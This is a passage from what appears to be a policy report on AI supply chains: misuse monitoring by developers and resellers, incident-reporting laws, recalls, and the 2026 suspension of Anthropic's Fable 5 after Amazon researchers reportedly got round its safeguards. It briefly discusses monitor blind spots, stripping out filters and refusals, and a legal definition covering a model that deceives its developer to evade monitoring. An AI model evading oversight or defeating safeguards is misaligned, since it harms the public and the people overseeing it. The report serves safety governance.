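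Customers also had little warning, because the sharing option went live with the model and the change appeared in a different activity log from the one many security tools monitored. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* complained that Amazon had stopped being a neutral broker and become "a passthrough". That was a fair criticism of the June terms, but the move to review inside Amazon addresses much of it.

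This resolves only part of the concern. Amazon's staff may still read a patient's questions. European critics had worried that US authorities could demand data that Anthropic held, and the same worry applies to Amazon, which is also an American company. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to whichever region has spare capacity, Amazon stores the content in the region that processed it, which may not be where the patient lives.

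EU data protection law generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. The amount Amazon keeps for monitoring depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only what a classifier flags, which avoids storing questions from nearly all innocent patients. But in case A the classifier might flag none of the five questions, and Amazon would then have no record from which to connect them later. For the Fable models, Amazon keeps everything, which gives it a much better chance of noticing the series but means storing a month of ordinary people's medical questions.

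The most serious misuse can be spread over many sessions, so Anthropic has a good reason to store everything from models that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks. That reason is much weaker for a less capable model that answers questions about leaflets, and Anthropic has not applied the rule to its older models. The purpose of storage should also stay narrow. Amazon's service terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, allow storage "for the sole purpose" of detecting violations, and Anthropic's policy limits its own human review to a small group of approved staff whose access it records in a tamper-proof log. Some EFS customers also wanted their own cleared employees to do the reviewing, because rules in regulated industries may limit who can see legal advice or drug-safety reports.

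### Two monitors, or none

Having several companies monitor the same request is worth the money only if they notice different things. Suppose the chatbot company and the reseller each catch 60% of serious misuse. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. If they run the same filter on the same text, they miss the same cases and together still catch only 60%.

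The chatbot company should therefore use what only it knows, such as the user's history and the purpose of the product. It could flag any conversation that has nothing to do with medicines, a rule that would make no sense for a reseller. It can also make misuse harder, for example by limiting the length of questions or answering from a fixed set of approved texts, both of which OpenAI recommends. The reseller or developer is better placed to look for attacks that appear across many products.

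Each company may relax because the other is watching. If both let their detection rate fall to 40%, together they catch 64%, little better than one careful company would have managed alone. Their documents make it easy for each to rely on the other. Amazon holds customers responsible for what their users type, while a customer that has agreed to 30 days of storage and human review might reasonably assume that Amazon is handling misuse. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* advises integrators to understand their users and anticipate misuse, but does not require them to.

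Contracts could reduce the problem by specifying which kinds of misuse each company looks for, in which data, and how quickly it tells the other. A company that promises to monitor and does it carelessly may also be liable under section 324A. The companies should then test the arrangement. Anthropic could have somebody send imitation attacks through Bedrock to see whether Amazon's reviewers notice, and the chatbot company could do the same with its own filter. A contract that merely requires "human review" doesn't show Anthropic how much misuse the reviewers find.

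### How much do monitors catch?

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, its new safety classifier blocked a reported attack technique more than 99% of the time, according to Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026). That is a good result against one known technique, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new techniques or a slow series of innocent-looking questions, or how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect only "a small portion of traffic" and acknowledges that they may flag legitimate research, but gives no figure for either.

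False alarms matter because serious misuse is probably rare. If ten out of a million conversations were dangerous, a monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours, and over 99% of the people whose conversations were read would have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason for OpenAI to wait for repeated high scores before it cuts off a company. A reseller also can't learn much from a developer's detection rate without knowing the false alarm rate.

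### Open-weight models

Monitoring an open-weight model depends on who runs it. When Amazon hosts OpenAI's gpt-oss models, it can automatically scan requests as they pass through, but it does not store any for later abuse detection, whereas it does store flagged requests to OpenAI's other models. Publishing a model's weights does not prevent a host from storing requests.

If the chatbot company runs the model on its own machines, no other company can examine the requests, except a pharmacy chain that asks for the logs. OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against rules the operator writes, so a small company doesn't have to build its own classifier. The chatbot company could run one of these models on each question and again on the whole conversation, without sending a patient's words to anyone else. But it would see only its own users' requests,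 so it couldn't tell that the same attacker was trying nine other chatbots.

This works only if the company wants to monitor. Somebody who downloads a model to misuse it will switch the filter off, and may fine-tune away the refusals the developer trained into it. Companies outside the chain, such as sites that distribute modified models, may notice what people advertise, but they don't see the conversations either. The developer can search public forums for new attacks and try out products as an ordinary customer. Beyond that, it relies on people who see the harm to report it.

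## Who must report an incident, to whom and how fast

The person who sees harm from an AI product is usually a customer, a patient or an employee of the company using it. The EU and three US states now require some companies to report serious harm to the authorities. But the state laws put the whole duty on the developer, which is often the last to find out. In case B, the pharmacy chain hears about the wrong dose first, and no state law requires it to tell anyone.

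### What counts as an incident

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an illness that puts someone in hospital as serious harm. The AI system can be an indirect cause, as when it misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. But the draft excludes harm from unexpected misuse, which makes case A hard to classify. Chatbot developers know that some people will try to trick their systems, but the user in case A may have found a method nobody expected.

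The US states set a much higher bar. When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it defined a "critical safety incident" as any of the following, and New York and Illinois use nearly the same words:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
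- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. The wrong dose in case B would almost certainly not qualify, even if the patient died.

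### The duties and deadlines

In the table, a "frontier developer" is a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 26(5)** | Deployer of a high-risk system | It identifies a serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately | 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
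| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | Provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | The national authority where it happened; the AI Office for some systems | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Same dates as Article 26(5) |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Developer of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
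| **EU code of practice** | Developers that signed it | A serious incident involving their model | As under Article 55 | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; a way to comply with Article 55 |
| **California SB 53** | Frontier developer | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
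| **New York RAISE Act** | Frontier developer | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Frontier developer | A reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has happened | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

All three states also require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

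The postponement of the high-risk rules covers incident reporting too, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains.

Article 73 probably won't cover harm to patients in case B. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, medical device providers will use the article only to report breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to patients stays under the EU's medical device rules, which already give a manufacturer 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone dies or suffers an unanticipated serious deterioration in health. So if the pharmacy chatbot is a medical device, the chatbot company has a reporting duty today. If it isn't, Article 73 probably won't apply at all, because advice on medicines is not among the Act's sensitive purposes and so the chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk.

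Article 73 is also unclear about when the 15-day reporting limit starts. It runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a deployer learns of an incident and tells the provider 12 days later. If the limit runs from when the deployer became aware, the provider has three days left. If the quoted words only cover a deployer that reports because it can't reach the provider, the provider has the full 15. The second reading is fairer, and the draft guidance seems to adopt it for the 15-day limit, though it also mentions the deployer's awareness when it discusses critical infrastructure.

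### Who the state laws leave out

None of the three state laws requires an integrator, reseller, deployer or user to tell the developer about harm. Any of these parties may report to the state through the channel each law provides for the public. But the agencies must review reports from developers, while they only "may" review reports from anyone else.

The developer's reporting deadline runs from when it discovers the incident or learns enough to believe that one has happened, so a developer that hears nothing misses no deadline. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, are under some pressure to look for incidents because they must publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They can be fined for not following the framework, but they write it themselves. California's framework duty is already in force, while the Illinois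 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays its version until 2028.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois and New York. Developers don't have to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, although California and Illinois encourage them to.

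The 24-hour rule is also limited because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that someone has already been harmed. So the rule doesn't oblige a developer to warn the police if it discovers a user planning a chemical attack. The rule would apply to an ongoing attack, or to a model that was deceiving its developer and might soon hurt someone.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, would have excluded the original developer from the reporting duty when an unaffiliated company modified its model. The modifier would have taken over the duty only if it met the definition of a frontier developer. Hardly any modifier uses enough compute to meet that definition, so the draft might have left most modified models with no one responsible for reporting incidents. Legislators dropped the exclusion before the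 bill became law, so to avoid reporting, a developer would now have to argue that a modified version is no longer one of "its" models.

New York's governor took a more sensible approach. She wrote in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that a developer reporting an incident with a model someone else has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. The reporting section itself, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), doesn't include this, but it doesn't prevent it either. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another company was responsible for the harm.

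New York could narrow the gap without a new law. A clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state's new office consider further reporting requirements, including requirements to provide information after an incident. The office might, for example, make each developer explain how customers can report harm to the developer. It is less clear that the office could impose duties on the customers.

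The EU rules do more to move information up the chain. Article 26(5) will require deployers to tell the provider of a high-risk system about a serious incident. Under the code of practice, developers should look for incidents in sources such as news reports and make it easier for modifiers, integrators and users to report them. But once the chatbot company knows about the wrong dose, the incident rules do not clearly require it to tell the model's developer, and they give a cloud reseller no role unless it counts as a distributor.

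### The hospital and the device maker

US medical device rules deal with a similar problem, since hospitals see injuries and manufacturers know how the devices work. In 1986, Congress's investigative office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that the most serious problems were the least likely to reach it. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990.

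Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, reports travel like this:

1. A hospital learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It has ten working days to report.
2. It sends a report of a serious injury to the manufacturer. It sends a report of a death to both the manufacturer and the FDA. If it doesn't know who made the device, it reports the injury to the FDA instead.
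3. The manufacturer investigates and reports to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning about the event. The limit is five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.
4. The hospital sends the FDA a yearly summary of its reports, which lets the agency check whether manufacturers passed them on.

Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This rule covers many of the near misses that the AI laws leave out.

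The hospital doesn't have to prove the device was at fault, and a report is not an admission. Federal law also keeps a hospital's report out of private lawsuits, unless the hospital knew it contained false information. These protections make it easier for a nurse to report a suspicion before anyone knows what went wrong.

The comparison has limits. A hospital usually knows who made a device because the name is on it, but a pharmacy chain may not know which model its chatbot uses. The FDA's list of facilities that must report includes hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices, and it doesn't mention retail pharmacies. An AI rule copied from the FDA's would have to cover a much wider range of businesses, many with no safety staff.

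### The shop and the 24-hour rule

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers alike to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must also report a product that breaks certain safety rules.

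The Commission's regulations, in 16 CFR Part 1115, require a report within 24 hours of obtaining that information. A company that is unsure may investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days. The report need not admit that the product is defective.

Two rules reduce the burden on sellers. A distributor or retailer can write to the manufacturer describing the problem and send a copy to the Commission, or forward information it has received from another company. Nobody has to report if they actually know that the Commission has already been adequately informed, though a shop can't just assume that the manufacturer has reported.

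Copying a regulator in on complaints is the most useful idea here for AI. A reseller could take a few minutes to forward a complaint about a wrong dose to the developer, with a copy to the regulator, even if it couldn't tell whether the base model or the fine-tuning caused the error.

### Case B, day by day

Suppose that in March 2027 the pharmacy chain operates in an EU country and the chatbot counts as a medical device. The base model poses systemic risk under EU law and used enough compute for the state laws to cover it. The developer has signed the code of practice. None of the companies is trying to hide anything.

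| Date | What happens | Reporting clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The chatbot gives the wrong dose and the patient takes it | None |
| 2 March | A hospital admits the patient; the doctors suspect an overdose but don't know about the chatbot | None for the companies |
| 5 March | The family complains to the pharmacy chain | None under the AI Act until August 2028 |
| 12 March | The pharmacy chain sends the complaint and the conversation to the chatbot company | Device rules: 27 March |
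| 24 March | The chatbot company reports to the device authority and opens a support ticket with the reseller | None for the reseller |
| 7 April | The reseller passes the ticket to the developer | Article 55, on the code's timetable: 22 April |

(The device deadline assumes that the chatbot company had anticipated dosing errors, as it should have. Otherwise it would be 22 March, and the company would be late.)

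Every company meets its deadline, yet the AI Office may first hear about the model on 22 April, 52 days after the patient took the dose. The chatbot company could also have reported only to the device authority, and the developer might then never have known. The three states receive no report because only one person was hurt.

The delay also damages the investigation. If the reseller keeps prompts for 30 days, as Amazon does for some models, it deletes its copy of the conversation by 31 March, a week before the developer starts looking. The chatbot company may still have the text, but not the reseller's record of which model version answered. Article 73 will require a provider to tell the authorities before it alters a system in ways that could affect later evaluation of the cause. The draft guidance gives changes to log files as an example. That rule binds the provider of the high-risk system,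 so it wouldn't by itself stop a reseller from deleting its records on schedule. Whoever first passes on a complaint should ask every company above it in the supply chain to keep the relevant logs.

From August 2028, Article 26(5) will require the pharmacy chain to tell the chatbot company immediately, which should eliminate most of the week's delay between 5 and 12 March. It will not shorten the two weeks the ticket spends with the reseller.

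### Case A, day by day

Suppose the user in case A carries out an attack with the chemical. None of the state laws limits mandatory reporting to harm inside the state, so an attack in the EU could still lead to reports in the US.

| Date | What happens | Reporting clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 March | The user obtains the chemical advice through five questions | None |
| 9 March | A reviewer at the reseller notices the questions and warns the chatbot company, which locks the account | None, because nobody has been harmed |
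| 20 March | The user releases the chemical and seriously injures 60 people | None, because no company in the chain knows its product was involved |
| 22 March | The police arrest the user and find the conversation | None |
| 30 March | The police ask the chatbot company for its records | None for the chatbot company |
| 12 April | The chatbot company tells the developer | New York and Illinois: 15 April; California and the EU code: 27 April |

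A report on 9 March, eleven days before the attack, would have been the most useful. The reseller and the chatbot company both knew that somebody had obtained dangerous information, but none of the laws in the table required either of them to tell the police, a regulator or the developer.

After the attack, the developer must send mostly the same facts to the AI Office, the California and New York agencies, and two recipients in Illinois. It may also have to tell the police if the chemical still threatens people. All three state laws let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated, which could reduce the duplication. Illinois accepts only a federal rule that also requires independent audits, so one federal report might not satisfy all three states.

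If the attack had injured six people, the state reports would no longer be required, but the EU report still would be. The developer might also avoid the state reports by showing that the same information was publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, or that the model did not give expert-level help.

Reserving a 72-hour emergency report for very large disasters is reasonable, but regulators who hear only about those will learn little about how to prevent them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the reporting of near misses as a separate choice from a system's other features. A legislature could do the same, keeping the short deadline for disasters and adding a simpler report with a longer deadline for events like the one on 9 March.

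### Three ways to divide the duty

A law could make one company responsible for reporting, as the state laws do, or make every company report, as consumer-product law does. It could also make each company report to the one above it in the supply chain, with direct reporting to the regulator as a backup. The medical device rules are close to this approach.

The next table applies each design to case B. It assumes that under the second design, each company reports to the regulator within 24 hours of learning about the harm. Under the third, each company has two working days to tell its supplier, and the pharmacy chain must also send the regulator a short notice within two working days if someone has died or been hospitalized. The developer then files the full report.

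| | Only the developer reports | Every company reports | Report upward, with a backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator first hears** | By 22 April | 6 March | 9 March |
| **Developer learns** | 7 April | 7 April, unless the regulator tells it sooner | 15 March |
| **Reports to the regulator about one patient** | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **If one company stays silent** | The regulator may hear nothing | It hears from the companies that know | It still hears from the pharmacy chain, unless that is the silent one |

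Naming one reporter helps the regulator, which then knows whom to blame for a missing report and receives a single account from a company with technical staff. If the law named the chatbot company instead of the developer, the regulator would hear about the incident by 27 March on the timetable above. That works well when the fault is in the product, but if the fault is in the base model, ten chatbot companies might each report one odd case to a different authority, and none of them would know about the other nine.

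Requiring everyone to report is the best protection against a company that hides bad news. The main drawback is the number of reports. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, even though it asks hospitals to send most injury reports to the manufacturer. AI products have far more users than most devices, and many complaints will turn out to be misunderstandings. A shared incident number would help the regulator group four reports about one patient and avoid counting that patient four times. The consumer-product rule, which excuses a company from reporting once it actually knows the regulator has been informed, would also help.

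The European Commission is trying to make reports comparable across regimes by aligning with the common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). For now, high-risk systems and models with systemic risk have separate templates. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* advises companies covered by both duties to align their processes where they can. That helps a developer that also makes products, but it doesn't link the chatbot company's report to the developer's.

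Reporting upward with a backstop does best overall in case B. The regulator learns of the incident three days later than under the second design, but the developer learns more than three weeks sooner and can check whether other products have the same fault. This design also suits near misses, most of which could be reported up the chain without notifying the regulator. But it depends on each company knowing its supplier. An integrator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no reseller above it, and one that buys from an unauthorised relay may be reporting to a company that wants no record. Developers would need a public address for reports, and integrators would need a way to report directly to the regulator.

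A report passed up a chain of contracts reaches only one developer, but some faults affect models from several, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports of AI flaws and shared infrastructure for sending them to everyone the flaws may affect. The proposal mainly concerns researchers who find flaws, but resellers could send reports through the same infrastructure.

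### Confidentiality and fear of liability

Each design puts different people's confidential information at risk. In case B, the conversation contains a patient's medical details. The developer needs the question, the answer, the model version and the settings, but rarely the patient's name. The pharmacy chain could keep the name and send an incident number instead, so investigators could ask for more if necessary. Under the second design, four companies might send the same medical details to the regulator, which makes a leak more likely.

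Companies also want to protect trade secrets and their reputations. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and their agencies will publish only anonymised summaries. The first are due in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality makes honest reports more likely, but a summary that comes a year later is no use to a second pharmacy chain whose chatbot has the same fault. The agencies may pass reports to other government bodies, and the reporting provisions do not oblige them to warn companies that use the model. A short alert that described the fault without naming the reporter would protect most of what the exemption is meant to protect. (Whether anyone then has to withdraw the product is a separate decision.)

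Fear of liability is harder to deal with. The chatbot company may worry that its report will help the patient sue it or lead the developer to cut off its access. Receiving the report also creates a risk for the developer, because it can no longer say that it didn't know. If the law requires only the developer to report, the companies with the best information have reasons not to share it and no duty that outweighs those reasons.

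The state laws do little to stop a company's report from being used against it in court. Exempting a report from public-records requests doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its copy, and none of the three reporting provisions bars its use as evidence. The rule for hospitals is a better model. A legislature could keep a report made in good faith out of private lawsuits while leaving the underlying facts, such as the chatbot's logs, open to the patient. The patient could still prove that the chatbot gave the wrong dose, but couldn't use the company's warning to the developer as an admission of fault.

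Contracts need a similar protection. A developer could promise not to suspend a customer merely for reporting an incident promptly, while keeping the right to act on what the report reveals if the danger continues. A careful developer would give up very little by making that promise. Without it, a small integrator that depends on one model has to weigh the safety of other companies' patients against the survival of its own business, and the reporting deadline starts only after it has decided.

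## Withdrawing or recalling a model that many products depend on

A developer that learns its model recommends adult doses for children must decide whether to keep supplying the model while it looks for the cause. Switching the model off would also disrupt any other products that use it, such as a law firm's research tool or a bank's help desk. US accident law rarely obliges a company to recall anything, although statutes can require recalls of cars, medical devices and household goods. EU law will require recalls of high-risk AI systems. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models became unavailable in a single evening, which was an unplanned test of resellers' and integrators' fallbacks.

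### From a new filter to a full shutdown

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early list of what a developer can do about a dangerous model that people already use. They suggested restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, banning certain uses and shutting the model down. They had catastrophes in mind, such as help with biological weapons, but most of these measures would also work for errors such as a wrong dose. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later placed the measures on a spectrum and advised developers to set thresholds for using them.

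For a fault that could affect any user, the main options run from mildest to strongest:

1. A **new filter** blocks certain requests or answers, such as any answer that gives a child's dose.
2. A **restricted feature** takes away one ability, such as searching a medicines database.
3. A **rollback** returns customers to an older version.
4. A **suspension** stops the model for everyone until the developer has fixed it.
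5. A **full withdrawal** ends supply for good.

The table shows who can carry out each one.

| Measure | Hosted model | Fine-tuned version of a hosted model | Open-weight model on the integrator's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New filter** | Whoever runs the servers, or the integrator in its own product | The same companies | The integrator |
| **Restricted feature** | The same companies | The same companies | The integrator |
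| **Rollback** | The host, or the integrator if the older version is still on sale | The modifier, if it kept an earlier version and the host still runs its base model | The integrator, if it kept the older files |
| **Suspension** | The host, often at the developer's request | The host; suspending the base model can stop every version built on it | The integrator |
| **Full withdrawal** | The developer; a reseller can only stop its own sales | The developer or host, by retiring the base model | Nobody, for all copies; the developer can only take down its download page |

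Fine-tuning makes a rollback harder because the changes are specific to one base model. To return to an older base model, the chatbot company usually has to repeat the fine-tuning and retest the result.

Developers cannot recall weights they have released, because the downloaded files run without contacting the developer and anyone who has them can copy them. Publishing a corrected version doesn't replace the old one on other people's machines. Withdrawing the licence might persuade a company with lawyers to stop using the model, but it would not disable any copies. O'Brien and colleagues left open-source models out of their framework because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable for them. Cloud platforms that host an open-weight model can still remove their own copies.

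### Warnings and recalls in US accident law

Two sections of the *Restatement (Third)* cover what a company owes after a sale. Under section 10, a seller or distributor can be liable for not warning people about a danger if a reasonable seller would have done so. All of these conditions must hold:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk
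- it can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

Not every state accepts this duty. Where it applies, a hosted model meets the second and third conditions more easily than an appliance such as a toaster, because the server operator knows which accounts used the model recently. In case B, the developer would have to send the warning through the reseller, and it would reach the pharmacies only if the chatbot company passed it on.

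The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11, a company can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the company has volunteered to carry one out. Even then, it is liable only if it acts carelessly. The American Law Institute reasoned that companies would face enormous costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older products. It also thought legislatures and agencies were better placed than courts to decide when a recall is worthwhile.

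The argument about cost is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can replace in one place, although customers may then have to rebuild their products. Recall also fits hosted models poorly, because a developer that leaves a faulty model running keeps supplying new answers, whereas a toaster maker has finished supplying a toaster once it is sold. A court could treat this continued supply as selling a defective product, or as ordinary carelessness, without applying section 11.

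Congress has imposed recall duties one industry at a time. The FDA can order the recall of a medical device that is reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to repair, replace or refund a product that poses a substantial hazard. Car makers that find a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the cars' owners, and fix the defect for free. No comparable federal statute covers AI models in general.

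### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese parts supplier, made airbag inflators whose propellant could deteriorate in heat and humidity. Some then exploded and threw metal fragments at the people in the car. The explosions killed at least 28 people in the United States, where the recall grew to about 67 million airbags.

When several makers' cars contain the same defective part, US rules require the supplier to report the defect in the part and each car maker to report on its own cars. The law also treats a defect in the part as a defect in the car, so the car maker has to notify the owners and pay for the repair, whatever it later recovers from the supplier.

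Recalls were slow under this division. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008 and more in the following years. In late 2014 NHTSA demanded a nationwide recall of the driver's-side inflators. Takata refused, arguing that the agency could order recalls only from makers of vehicles or replacement parts. Honda extended its own recall nationwide anyway. Takata declared the inflators defective in May 2015, in filings that covered nearly 34 million vehicles. Replacement parts were scarce, so that November NHTSA ordered the car makers to coordinate their repairs and fix the most dangerous cars first.

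Dealers did the repairs at the car makers' expense. Takata went bankrupt in 2017 and left the car makers with much of the cost. Federal law forbids dealers to deliver a new car under recall before repairing it, but it doesn't stop them from selling a used one unrepaired.

A similar rule for AI would require the developer to announce the fault in its model, and each integrator to correct its own product and tell its customers. A reseller would stop selling the faulty version to new customers and forward the developer's notice to existing ones. Replacement would be easier than in the Takata recall because software doesn't run short as inflators did. But an integrator that switches back to an older version from the same developer could find the same fault in it, just as some car owners received a new Takata inflator of the same type as a temporary fix and had to return for another.

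### The recall case against Amazon

A reseller may argue that it only passes on what others make. Amazon made this argument after the Consumer Product Safety Commission brought an administrative case against it in July 2021. The case concerned goods that other companies sold on Amazon's website and that Amazon stored and shipped, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm, children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules, and hair dryers without protection against electric shock.

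The statute exempts a logistics company that "solely" receives, holds or transports goods it doesn't own. In July 2024 the Commission ruled that Amazon did much more than that and was therefore a distributor, responsible for recalling more than 400,000 items. Amazon had already stopped the sales, told buyers about a potential safety problem and given them credit. The Commission found this inadequate, and its final order in January 2025 required Amazon to issue clearer notices and to refund buyers who showed that they had destroyed or disposed of the product. Amazon challenged the order in a federal court in Maryland that March, arguing again that it was a logistics provider and also that the Commission's structure was unconstitutional.

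However that challenge ends, a cloud platform that runs a model would struggle to claim that it merely transports the model. The dispute over Amazon's messages also matters here, because a pharmacy notified of a "potential issue" with a model would not know from that whether to switch its chatbot off.

### Correction, withdrawal and notice under the AI Act

The EU has written these duties down in advance for high-risk AI systems. Articles 20, 23 and 24 of the AI Act divide them like this:

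- **The provider** must act immediately if it has reason to think that its system breaks the Act. It must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where relevant, importers and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.
- **An importer** must not put a system on the market if it has sufficient reason to think that the system breaks the Act. It must tell the provider and the authorities about a danger, and cooperate with any measures the authorities take.
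- **A distributor** that has already supplied a system it considers unlawful must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that the provider, the importer or another responsible company does. It must also report a danger immediately.

A distributor usually can't repair an AI system itself, so it's important that it can make someone else do it. But its duty depends on what it knows, and a distributor that never asks how a system performs will know little. Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that following the instructions could endanger people.

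These duties will take effect with the other high-risk rules, and they may not cover a reseller that sells only access to a model. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the pharmacy chatbot is a medical device, EU device law already requires the chatbot company to correct or recall it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

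On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected security partners. Two days later Amazon, which resells Claude and is a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials.

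Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, while a source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details. The written order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

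Customers had almost no warning. Anthropic reported the suspension on its status page at about 8:50 p.m., judging by the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon posted its notice at 9:26 p.m., according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Amazon said in the notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, and that other models still worked. On the same day GitHub (2026), whose Copilot coding assistant offers a choice of models, told its users that it had suspended Fable 5. Customers get more time and guidance when a retirement is planned. On 31 July GitHub gave a month's notice that it would retire six other models, and suggested a replacement for each.

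The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that running sessions failed and new requests switched automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The switch seems to have covered only Anthropic's own products. *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an unsigned web article, says API requests returned errors until developers chose another model.

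Integrators with their own switching system did better. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) reports that Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, moved its customers' AI agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 with no downtime, though Spiro was also promoting the product. Other developers went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, which The Next Web considered a significant downgrade for work that was mostly coding. Kilo, a gateway that sells the alternatives, promoted MiniMax M3 in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos to Work*. Several companies host this open-weight model, and nobody can switch it off everywhere.

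The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model was working on Bedrock on 1 July. The fix was a new filter, the mildest measure on the list. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. However, the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

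### Stop at once, or wait?

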